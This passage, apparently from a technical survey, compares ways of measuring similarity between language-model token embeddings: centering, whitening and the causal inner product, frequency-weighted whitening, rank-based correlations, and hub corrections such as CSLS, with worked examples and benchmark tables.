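Earlier, we approximated the raw cosine of two tokens by q + (1 − q) ρ, where q is the average cosine of the matrix and ρ is the cosine after centering. With GPT-2's q of 0.27, pairs with ρ = 0, 0.3 and 0.6 have raw cosines of 0.27, 0.49 and 0.71, which keep the same order and relative spacing. Multiplying the cosines by a positive constant and adding another constant doesn't change their correlation with human ratings, so if the approximation were exact, centering would have no effect on these benchmarks.

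The isotropy score mainly measures the length of the mean vector, so centering improves it whether or not the ranking improves. *Zipfian Whitening* (Yokoi, Kurita and colleagues, 2024) compared original and repaired versions of three older sets of word vectors and found practically no correlation between a set's average cosine and its performance on a sentence similarity benchmark.

Centering can change the ranking only where the approximation fails, which happens when tokens contain different amounts of the shared component, and the new ranking is not always better. Suppose half the tokens are common, with a component of 1 along the mean vector's direction, and half are rare, with a component of 3. The mean component is 2, so centering leaves every common token with −1 and every rare token with +1. Tokens of similar frequency still share a component, and a common token and a rare one now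 have opposite signs in that direction. Something like this may be why plain centering hurt the cased BERT models, but Biś and colleagues did not test this.

Centering changes little when the average cosine is already close to zero, as in the input embeddings of Llama 3.1 8B, because there is almost no mean vector to subtract. It matters for models like Gemma 7B or GPT-Neo, where it makes the cosines easier to interpret even if it barely changes the neighbour lists. It also doesn't remove spelling variants from those lists, since *Kronecker Embeddings* found them among embeddings that were already centered.

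### Whitening gives the same cosine in all equivalent models

In an untied model, one can shift and stretch the unembeddings without changing any probability, and this can give a pair of tokens almost any cosine. Whitening makes these changes harmless. Suppose an equivalent model has the unembeddings e_i′ = A e_i + c, where A is an invertible matrix and c is any vector. The mean, the centered vectors and the covariance matrix are then

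m′ = A m + c

r_i′ = e_i′ − m′ = A r_i

C′ = A C Aᵀ

and the whitened dot product is

r_i′ᵀ C′⁻¹ r_j′ = r_iᵀ Aᵀ (Aᵀ)⁻¹ C⁻¹ A⁻¹ A r_j = r_iᵀ C⁻¹ r_j

Both A and c cancel. The lengths in the cosine's denominator come from the case i = j, so the whitened cosine is the same in both models. This requires only that the embeddings vary in all d directions, since otherwise C has no inverse. *Provable Subspace Identification of Nonlinear Multi-view CCA* (2026) uses the same property for learned representations in general, where whitening leaves a rotation or reflection as the only linear ambiguity.

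In the example with four vectors, multiplying every second coordinate by 10 changes the raw cosine of (3, 1) and (3, −1) from 0.8 to −0.83. With the top component removed, the cosine changes from −1 to 1, because the second coordinate now has the larger variance. The whitened cosine stays at 0. Centering alone protects only against a shift, as Yao and colleagues point out. Cain's whitening for hidden states uses the average of hhᵀ without subtracting the mean, so it protects against stretching but not against a shift.

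This fully answers the rescaling objection for untied unembeddings. It doesn't show that the whitened cosine measures anything useful, because many other quantities are also invariant. For example, the derivation still works if each token has a fixed weight in m and C, and different weights give different cosines.

Whitening isn't always needed for this purpose. Tied models such as GPT-2 and Gemma 3 generally lack the freedom to stretch their embeddings. In untied models with a final RMSNorm, folding the gain into the unembeddings and centering them removes that freedom without forcing every direction to have equal variance. Lee and colleagues also found high correlations between the raw cosines of related models, which is some evidence that training doesn't use the freedom arbitrarily.

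Yao and colleagues accept the reply that training produces one particular set of parameters, whose geometry is a fact about that model. But they add that anyone who wants to claim more should show that the geometry is stable across random seeds and training runs. Both raw and whitened cosines can change between seeds and runs.

### The causal inner product

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) reach whitening by a different argument in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*. They see no reason to prefer the ordinary dot product, given the same freedom to shift and stretch the embeddings, so they look for an inner product that fits the structure of language.

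A concept here is something about the output that can change in isolation, such as its language or whether it refers to a man or a woman. Two concepts are causally separable if they can vary independently. The choice between English and French is separable from the choice between male and female, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. It is not separable from the choice between English and Russian. An inner product is causal if it makes the directions of any two causally separable concepts perpendicular.

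Finding it by checking many pairs of concepts would be impractical, so Park and colleagues add an assumption about the vocabulary. If one draws a token uniformly at random, its value on one concept should tell us nothing about its value on a separable concept. Knowing that a random word is French, for example, says little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. Let g_1, …, g_d be the directions of d mutually separable concepts, and G the matrix with these directions as its columns. If a causal inner product xᵀMy exists, then

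M⁻¹ = G Gᵀ and Gᵀ C⁻¹ G = D

where D is a diagonal matrix with positive entries. The assumption leaves D open, and Park and colleagues say they have no principle for choosing it. They set D to the identity, which gives M = C⁻¹. The inner product of two differences between unembeddings x and y is then xᵀC⁻¹y, the ordinary dot product after whitening.

A different D would fit the theory equally well. It would keep separable concepts perpendicular but change the weight of each one, which would change the cosine between two tokens that differ in several concepts. The argument therefore supports using some causal inner product more than whitening in particular.

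Park and colleagues tested the theory on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2. They report that many concepts have a consistent direction among the unembeddings and that the estimated inner product respects the structure of meaning. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park et al. extended the approach to categories such as "animal" and tested it on Gemma and LLaMA-3 with over 900 concepts from WordNet, a database of English words and their relations. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* builds on the same inner product. All these tests concern directions for concepts, and none directly shows that the whitened cosine between two tokens measures similarity better than the raw one.

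### Perpendicular by construction

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, argue that the perpendicular directions come from the whitening. They reran the code from the study of categories on two word lists of their own. In the first, a list of emotions, words for joy were roughly perpendicular to the direction for sadness, whereas the researchers expected opposites to point in opposite directions. The second list contained meaningless categories, such as one with "toaster", "penguin" and "submarine", and these showed the same geometry as animals. The original animal categories also showed this geometry when the researchers replaced the trained unembeddings with random ones.

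Part of this is mathematically necessary. After whitening, the covariance matrix is the identity, so the squared projections of the token vectors onto any direction average exactly 1. The vectors' squared lengths average d, the number of dimensions. If their lengths are all similar, the squared cosine between a token and the rest of the vocabulary therefore averages about 1/d, as it does for random directions. This is true of any matrix with enough tokens, whether or not it encodes anything about language.

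The critique is convincing about what perpendicular concepts can prove, but some of its examples are weaker. It isn't obvious that joy and sadness should be opposites in a matrix used to predict words, since words for both fit many of the same contexts. A commenter on the post also points out that the category plots define each axis with the same words they then place on it, so even words from a nonsense category would end up on the expected side.

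High whitened cosines can still be meaningful despite the critique, because whitening fixes the average squared cosine but not which pairs have the high values. A whitened cosine of 0.3 in 768 dimensions is about eight standard deviations above zero, and a random matrix would almost never produce one that high. Yao and colleagues think the exchange became productive because Park and colleagues had stated their inner product, which turned a vague disagreement into a question about which inner product supports the claim.

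### What whitening does to noise

Whitening gives every direction the same influence, including those in which the embeddings barely vary. If these small variations are noise, whitening amplifies them.

Suppose two tokens are identical in 268 of GPT-2's 768 principal directions, and the other 500 contain only random noise, which makes up 5% of each vector's squared length. The cosine after centering is about 0.95. After whitening, the noise makes up 500/768 of the squared length, and the cosine drops to about 0.35. That is still far above chance, but a weaker relationship could easily become indistinguishable from chance. However, a low-variance direction isn't necessarily noise. A model can make good use of small differences in a direction where the hidden states are large, and the covariance matrix can't distinguish those differences from noise.

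A common compromise is to replace C⁻¹ with (C + εI)⁻¹, where ε is a small positive number and I is the identity matrix. This limits how much whitening amplifies directions with a variance far below ε. With ε = 1, the pair (3, 1) and (3, −1) has a cosine of 0.29, between the raw value of 0.8 and the fully whitened value of 0. But this gives up the invariance that justified whitening, because stretching the embeddings changes C but not εI.

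Removing the top components can discard meaning, because the strongest directions may carry it. Mu and Viswanath found that the top two components of their word vectors clearly reflect word frequency, which supports removing them if one is interested in meaning. How many more can be removed safely has to be tested. In RoBERTa-large, removing 11 components (about d/100, where d is the embedding dimension) lowered the correlation with strict similarity ratings from 54.54 to 50.93, while length-scaled centering lowered it only to 54.18.

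Inspecting the components before removing them can reduce this risk. If the tokens at the two ends of a component differ mainly in frequency, or if one end consists of unused placeholders, removing it is easy to defend. If one end contains, say, French words, removing it discards information the model uses.

### Should every token count equally?

The mean and covariance above treat "the" and a token that the model almost never saw as equally important. Yokoi and colleagues think this is a mistake. A row of an embedding matrix stands for a word type, and the type occurs many times in text. In the English text they cite, "the" is over a million times as frequent as "isotropy". If one wants the average over words as people use them, each vector has to count in proportion to its frequency p_i:

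m_p = Σ_i p_i e_i

C_p = Σ_i p_i (e_i − m_p)(e_i − m_p)ᵀ

Yokoi and colleagues call whitening with m_p and C_p Zipfian whitening, after Zipf's law, which describes how unequal word frequencies are. They tested it on GloVe and word2vec with a benchmark of sentence pairs. Each sentence's vector combines the vectors of its words. The scores are correlations with human ratings, multiplied by 100.

| Repair | GloVe | word2vec |
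|---|---|---|
| None | 46.17 | 56.98 |
| Centering, equal weights | 45.17 | 55.85 |
| Centering, frequency weights | 52.25 | 58.84 |
| Top components removed | 54.28 | 56.98 |
| Whitening, equal weights | 52.21 | 56.03 |
| Whitening, frequency weights | 66.92 | 66.50 |

Whitening slightly lowered word2vec's score when words were weighted equally, but raised it by almost ten points when they were weighted by frequency. In a related test on hidden states, whitening that gave all word types equal weight lowered BERT's score from 63.75 to 60.53, while the frequency-weighted version raised it to 64.91.

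These gains may not carry over to cosines between individual tokens. Yokoi and colleagues show that after Zipfian whitening, rarer and more informative words have longer vectors. Longer vectors count for more when the vectors of a sentence are added up, so "isotropy" influences the result more than "the" does. A cosine between two tokens doesn't depend on the vectors' lengths, so it loses this part of the benefit. Whitening also changes the vectors' directions, but the sentence benchmark can't separate that effect from the effect of length. The theory also fits language models imperfectly, because it associates ordinary softmax training with longer vectors for common words, whereas in GPT-2 common tokens tend to have shorter ones.

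Weighting tokens by frequency lets a few of them dominate the result. In a collection of news articles, Biś and colleagues found that the 85 most common tokens in BERT's vocabulary made up half of the text. These tokens would largely determine m_p. Directions that only rare tokens use would have a tiny weighted variance, so whitening would greatly enlarge them, along with any noise in the rare tokens' embeddings. For most models, one would also have to estimate token counts from some other body of text.

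Park and colleagues need to weight all tokens equally, because their assumption that separable concepts are uncorrelated only holds for tokens drawn uniformly from the vocabulary. In ordinary text, separable concepts can easily be correlated, for instance if the French texts in a collection are disproportionately about men, and frequency weights would include such correlations in C_p. The better weighting therefore depends on whether one wants to describe the vocabulary as a set of options or the language the model processes. With either weighting, the cosine is the same in all equivalent models, so invariance is not a reason to prefer one over the other.

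### Does a repaired cosine agree with the model?

None of the tests against human ratings shows whether a repair brings the cosine closer to the model's behaviour. For unembeddings, we can at least say when it would. The correlation between two tokens' logits, given in an earlier section, has the same form as the whitened cosine, with S, the covariance matrix of the final hidden states, in place of C⁻¹. Whitening therefore matches the model's behaviour if S is proportional to C⁻¹, that is, if the hidden states vary most where the unembeddings vary least. Plain centering matches it if the hidden states vary equally in all directions. For the pair (3, 1) and (3, −1), the right repair depends entirely on the hidden states:

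| Variance of hidden states along axes 1 and 2 | Correlation of the two logits | Repair that gives this value |
|---|---|---|
| 9 and 1 | 0.98 | None of them |
| 1 and 1 | 0.8 | Centering |
| 1 and 9 | 0 | Whitening |
| 0 and 1 | −1 | Removing the top component |

The theory of Park and colleagues gives a reason to expect the third row. It implies that changing concept k in the context moves the hidden state along C⁻¹g_k. If contexts vary independently and by equal amounts along all these directions, S is proportional to C⁻¹GGᵀC⁻¹. When D is the identity, GGᵀ equals C, so S is proportional to C⁻¹. But real contexts are unlikely to vary equally in tense, language and every other concept.

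Matrix factorization suggests the first row instead. When training penalizes the size of both matrices, as in one case Steck and colleagues analyzed, the user and item vectors spread most along the same directions. Whitening would then make the cosine reflect the model's behaviour less accurately. Neither argument applies exactly to a transformer, because its hidden states pass through a final normalization.

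*Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) compares the ordinary length of a difference x between two hidden states with √(xᵀCx), the length of x after multiplication by C^(1/2), where C is the covariance matrix of the unembeddings. This second length is the standard deviation, across the vocabulary, of the logit changes that x produces, so it directly measures an effect on the model's output. Whitening the unembeddings uses C^(−1/2) instead, so hidden states and unembeddings need different matrices.

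More recent work on current models has not settled which repair is best. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) projects the token embeddings of 301 words onto 28 semantic features in Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models and correlates the results with human ratings. It also relates the cosine between two features to the size of off-target effects, a question closer to the second standard. The repairs would be simple to compare directly on such a model. One could collect final hidden states from a few thousand passages, compute S, and check for a sample of token pairs whether the raw, centered or whitened cosine is closest to the correlation between the two tokens' logits.

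## Do rank-based measures do better than cosine?

A rank-based measure replaces numbers with their positions in an ordering, so the largest number gets the same rank whether it is 10 or 1,000. Embeddings can be compared using coordinate ranks or neighbour ranks. Coordinate ranks come from ordering the coordinates within each vector, and comparing two vectors by these orderings limits the influence of oversized coordinates. Neighbour ranks come from sorting a token's neighbours by cosine, so they don't change when all of that token's cosines rise by the same amount.

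### Ranking the coordinates

The usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation. It replaces each coordinate by its rank within its own vector and computes the ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks. Without ties, this equals

1 − 6 Σ_k D_k² / (d (d² − 1))

where D_k is the difference between the two ranks of coordinate k. The vectors u and v from the section on large coordinates have a cosine of 0.83, although they are exact opposites outside the first coordinate.

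| | Coordinate 1 | Coordinate 2 | Coordinate 3 | Coordinate 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u | 10 | 1 | −2 | 2 |
| Rank in u | 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| v | 10 | −1 | 2 | −2 |
| Rank in v | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

The rank differences are 0, 0, −2 and 2, so Spearman's correlation is 1 − 6 × 8 / 60 = 0.2. Kendall's correlation is based on the number of coordinate pairs that have the same order in both vectors, minus the number that have opposite orders. These vectors have three of each, so Kendall's correlation is 0.

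Spearman's correlation is 0.2 rather than −1 because the first coordinate has the top rank in both vectors. Timkey and van Schijndel note that rogue dimensions tend to occupy the top or bottom ranks. A shared top rank matters much less in a real model, because in d dimensions it adds 3(d − 1) / (d(d + 1)) to the correlation, which is 0.45 in four dimensions but only 0.004 in 768. If two 768-dimensional vectors shared one huge value and were exact opposites everywhere else, their Spearman correlation would be about −0.99, however large the shared value was.

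Spearman's correlation can be computed from the two vectors alone, unlike standardization. Its chance level is practically the same as cosine's, since the correlation between two independent random orderings has standard deviation 1/√(d − 1).

### Cosine as a correlation

Zhelezniak, Savkov and colleagues (2019) make the argument for using ranks on word vectors in *Correlation Coefficients and Semantic Textual Similarity*. They treat a vector's d coordinates as a sample of d observations, so comparing two words means correlating two samples. Pearson's correlation subtracts each vector's coordinate average and then takes the cosine, so it is identical to cosine similarity when those averages are zero. In three older sets of word vectors (GloVe, fastText and word2vec), only 0.03% of the averages were larger than 0.05 in absolute value.

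With cosine, as with Pearson's correlation, a single outlier can therefore hide the relationship between all the other observations. Zhelezniak and colleagues found a few prominent outliers in typical GloVe vectors and far weaker ones in word2vec. They compared cosine and Spearman's correlation on nine collections of word pairs with human ratings. The table shows each measure's agreement with the ratings, multiplied by 100, for three of the collections.

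| Vectors | Measure | SimLex-999 | Rare words | WordSim353, similarity part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | Cosine | 40.8 | 46.2 | 80.3 |
| GloVe | Spearman | 46.0 | 52.8 | 80.1 |
| fastText | Cosine | 50.3 | 59.5 | 84.0 |
| fastText | Spearman | 50.4 | 59.0 | 82.4 |
| word2vec | Cosine | 44.2 | 53.4 | 77.2 |
| word2vec | Spearman | 43.9 | 52.5 | 75.8 |

With GloVe, ranks improved results by a statistically significant amount on three of the nine collections and made no significant difference on the rest. With fastText and word2vec, ranks never improved results significantly, and for each model they made results significantly worse on two collections. This fits the explanation, because ranking discards information about the sizes of coordinates, which helps only if some of the sizes are misleading.

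Rank correlation did much better on sentence vectors, which Zhelezniak and colleagues made by averaging word vectors. On one set of sentence pairs, the score for fastText rose from 64.3 to 73.0. Many common words have outliers in their fastText vectors, and almost every sentence contains some of these words, so the averages have outliers too, even though most individual word vectors don't. A follow-up paper, *Correlations between Word Vector Sets* (2019), recommends rank correlation for both GloVe and fastText vectors, but the results above don't support that advice for individual fastText words.

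Like these word vectors, token embeddings give each token one fixed vector, so whether ranks help should again depend on outliers. Timkey and van Schijndel's r², the share of the variation in cosines that remains after removing the top coordinates, allows a rough comparison. With the top five removed, r² was 0.996 in GPT-2's embedding layer, 0.988 in word2vec and 0.930 in a different version of GloVe. GPT-2 is closer to word2vec, where ranks didn't help. RoBERTa's embedding layer, at 0.770, is a better candidate for rank-based measures.

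### Nineteen sentence encoders

The broadest comparison of cosine with rank correlation, *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026), covers sentence embeddings. It compares nineteen similarity measures on nineteen encoders, which are models that turn a sentence into a single vector. Ten of the encoders were trained to give similar sentences a high cosine. The other nine were plain language models such as GPT-2 and Qwen2.5-7B, for which Parupudi averaged the hidden states or used the last token's.

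Seven datasets supplied sentence pairs with gold labels, such as human similarity ratings or whether one sentence paraphrases the other. Each measure's score is the Spearman correlation between its values and the labels. (This use of Spearman ranks sentence pairs, not coordinates.)

Parupudi divided the encoders into two groups by the share of total variance in the coordinate with the highest variance. This share was above 1% in nine encoders and below 1% in ten. The table gives cosine's average score in each group and how far some alternatives scored above or below it.

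| | Nine encoders with concentrated variance | Ten well-spread encoders |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 0.324 | 0.602 |
| Spearman over coordinates | +0.053 | 0.000 |
| Manhattan distance (sum of absolute differences) | +0.028 | −0.001 |
| Euclidean distance | −0.006 | 0.000 |
| Dot product | −0.152 | −0.019 |

In the well-spread group, the best alternative for each encoder and dataset gained only 0.001 over cosine on average. Pearson's correlation and cosine differed by at most 0.0002 on every encoder and dataset, which extends Zhelezniak and colleagues' observation to much newer models.

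The variance share predicts how much an encoder gains from the best alternative, with a linear correlation of 0.95 and a rank correlation of 0.86. The linear correlation drops to 0.91 without GPT-2, which is an extreme case. The variance share also predicts the gain better than the training method does. E5-Mistral, though trained for cosine, has concentrated variance and benefits from the alternatives, while multilingual BERT, a plain language model, has well-spread variance and does not.

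To test whether dominant directions cause the problem, Parupudi removed the ten strongest principal directions from each encoder's embeddings. In the concentrated group, cosine's score rose from 0.324 to 0.417, and the best alternative's lead over cosine shrank by 87%. Removing ten random directions shrank that lead by 10%. In the well-spread group, removing the strongest directions lowered cosine's score by 0.014, probably because those directions carried useful information.

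This is good evidence that a few directions were responsible, but Parupudi doesn't call it proof because removing those directions also deletes whatever else they contain. The sample also has only one well-spread encoder on which cosine performs badly, so it can't fully separate the effect of geometry from that of a weak starting score. The same figures count against ranks as a remedy, since cosine with the dominant directions removed scored 0.42, higher than the roughly 0.38 from ranks with those directions kept.

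These results suggest what might happen with token matrices but don't establish it. In GPT-2, one coordinate holds 41% of the variance in the sentence embeddings, but removing the top coordinate from the token embedding layer barely changes the cosines. The diagnostic is easy to apply to a token matrix, by computing the variance of every coordinate and dividing the largest by the sum. However, the 1% threshold doesn't adjust for dimension. A coordinate reaches it with about 2.8 times the standard deviation of the others in 768 dimensions, but needs 6.4 times in 4,096.

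### The axes have to mean something

Rotating all the vectors leaves every cosine unchanged, but it can change the rank of every coordinate. The Hadamard rotation from the section on large coordinates turns u into (5.5, 2.5, 5.5, 6.5) and v into (4.5, 7.5, 4.5, 3.5). If equal values share the average of their ranks, the Spearman correlation falls from 0.2 to −1, while the cosine stays at 0.83.

In high dimensions, the effect of a random rotation is more predictable. It mixes so many coordinates that the values in each rotated vector closely follow a bell curve. For two vectors whose coordinates jointly follow a bell curve with mean zero, Spearman's correlation is approximately

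(6/π) arcsin(c/2)

where c is their cosine. This never differs from c by more than 0.018. The pair with 768 coordinates and one huge shared value shows what this means. If the shared value gives the pair a cosine of 0.83, its Spearman correlation is −0.99 on the original axes and about 0.82 after a typical random rotation. Any substantial advantage of coordinate ranks must therefore come from large values that happen to lie along the axes.

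Rank-based measures often do better than cosine in trained language models, but they depend on how embeddings align with the coordinate axes, and models don't need this alignment. After a compression method such as QuaRot rotates a model's residual stream, the input embeddings can have the same cosines as before but different coordinate ranks. Parupudi calls the variance share "basis-dependent" for a similar reason, but found that the share of the strongest principal direction predicts the rank measure's gains almost as well. Randomly rotating the same encoders' embeddings would test this dependence directly, and should eliminate most of the rank measure's advantage.

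Coordinate ranks also depend on the relative scale of the coordinates, because they compare different dimensions within one vector. For example, multiplying the second coordinate of both u and v by 20 changes their Spearman correlation from 0.2 to −0.4. *VocSim* (2025), a benchmark for audio embeddings, found a pattern much like Parupudi's. Rank correlation did best on averaged transformer embeddings, while cosine remained competitive for speech models with more evenly spread features. The paper's explanation relies partly on the incorrect claim that Spearman's correlation ignores the scale of each dimension.

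Ranks also don't remove a shared mean vector that is spread over many coordinates. If GPT-Neo's embeddings follow a bell curve, two unrelated tokens with a cosine of 0.90 should have a Spearman correlation of about 0.89, because the mean vector largely determines the order of the coordinates in both. Parupudi's results are consistent with this. Random sentences had an average cosine of about 0.70 in E5-large, but no coordinate held more than 0.2% of the variance, and using ranks gave practically no improvement for encoders of this kind. The mean vector has to be subtracted before ranking, as it does before taking a cosine.

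Some measures use the order of the coordinates but don't limit the influence of large ones. *Beyond Cosine Similarity* (Ai, 2026) proposes recos, which divides a positive dot product by the highest value that rearranging each vector's coordinates could give. For u and v, recos is 91/107 = 0.85, slightly higher than the cosine, because the dot product still contains the term 10 × 10. Over eleven models and seven sets of sentence pairs, recos raised the average score from 65.83 to 66.12. The gain was consistent but very small, and Ai acknowledges that agreement in order is hard to interpret when a space's meaningful directions don't align with its axes.

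Comparing the two measures can still show where the bell-curve approximation fails. In 768 dimensions, if a pair's cosine and Spearman correlation differ by more than about 0.05, the approximation probably fails for that pair, and oversized coordinates are the first thing to check.

### Ranking the neighbours

A neighbour rank is one token's position in another token's list of neighbours, sorted by cosine. Rotating the matrix doesn't change the rank, because it doesn't change the cosines. Raising or compressing all of a token's cosines doesn't change the ranks in its list either, as long as the order stays the same. Suppose a token's three nearest neighbours have cosines of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.4 after centering. With a mean vector as dominant as GPT-Neo's, the earlier approximation gives raw cosines of 0.97, 0.95 and 0.94, but the ranks are still 1, 2 and 3. Ranks are therefore useful for comparing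 two matrices whose cosines have different typical values, as Lopardo and colleagues did when they counted shared neighbours.

Rank-based measures don't correct distortions that change the order of a token's neighbors. If two rare tokens have a high cosine because both contain a lot of the mean vector, each also ranks high on the other's neighbor list. Hubs still appear on thousands of lists, and five ways of writing "run" still push "running" down to sixth place or lower. Shifting or stretching the unembeddings can also reorder the lists without changing any of the model's probabilities.

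Rank also doesn't show whether the nearest neighbour is close. Every token has a neighbour at rank 1, even a token whose embedding is still random. That neighbour typically has a cosine of about 0.15 among 50,000 random vectors in 768 dimensions, but it could have a cosine of 0.8 in another matrix. Nielsen and colleagues add that when all distances are almost equal, a little noise can change which point is closest.

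A lexical gap is a word with no direct equivalent in another language. Such a word still has a nearest neighbour in that language, so we can't identify the gap by rank. *Discovering Lexical Gaps Using Embeddings from Multilingual LLMs* (2026) instead uses the nearest neighbour's similarity score, with a correction for hubs.

### Correcting for hubs

The simplest correction keeps only mutual neighbours, pairs of tokens that appear on each other's nearest-neighbour lists. With lists of ten, no token can have more than ten mutual neighbours. The biggest hub among OPT's unembeddings is on 17,868 lists, so this rule discards at least 17,858 of those links. It can also discard real relationships, for example when a rare word's closest relative is a common word that has ten closer neighbours.

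Another method keeps a graded score. *Word Translation Without Parallel Data* (2017) introduced cross-domain similarity local scaling (CSLS) to match words between two languages. Applied to a single matrix, it becomes

CSLS(i, j) = 2 cos(e_i, e_j) − r_i − r_j

where r_i is the average cosine between token i and its nearest neighbours, usually ten. A hub is very close to many tokens, so its own average is high and lowers its score. In the following example, token i has an average of 0.50.

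| Candidate neighbour | Cosine with i | Candidate's own average | CSLS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hub | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| Ordinary token | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

The hub has the higher cosine, but the ordinary token ranks first after the correction. The z-score suggested earlier can't change the order of token i's candidates, because it adjusts all their cosines using the same mean and standard deviation, those of i's own cosines. CSLS also stays the same when a constant is added to every cosine, because the formula adds the constant twice and subtracts it twice.

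In the 2017 paper, CSLS significantly improved the accuracy of word translation. In the paper on lexical gaps, which used embeddings from multilingual language models, CSLS also ranked the correct translation first more often than raw cosine did. Both tests match words across languages, so they don't show that CSLS improves neighbour lists within one model's token matrix. But Nielsen and colleagues recommend some form of hub correction for comparing unembeddings, and list eleven existing methods.

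Replacing cosine with Euclidean distance makes the hub problem worse. In all five models that Nielsen and colleagues tested, the biggest hub among the unembeddings appeared in more nearest-neighbor lists with Euclidean distance than with cosine. In Llama-3-8B, it went from 9,633 lists to 75,630, more than half the vocabulary. Most of Pythia's hubs under Euclidean distance do not appear in a sample of its training data, which fits the suspicion that under-trained tokens become hubs.

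Hub corrections don't remove frequency effects. Under-trained tokens that all point in nearly the same direction are mutual neighbours. Suppose they have cosines of 0.9 with each other and 0.4 with a common token whose own average is 0.5. Before its own average is subtracted, an under-trained token's CSLS score is 0.9 with another under-trained token and 0.3 with the common token, so the under-trained tokens still fill the top of its neighbour list.

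A CSLS value is also a poor measure of how close two tokens are. If eleven spellings of a word all have a cosine of 0.8 with each other, and no closer neighbours, each pair scores 1.6 − 0.8 − 0.8 = 0. In a random matrix of GPT-2's size, a token and its nearest neighbour, which are similar only by chance, score about 0.03. The unrelated pair scores higher because CSLS subtracts less for isolated vectors. CSLS can help choose among one token's candidates, but judging whether the chosen neighbour is close still requires comparing its cosine with a chance baseline from the same matrix.
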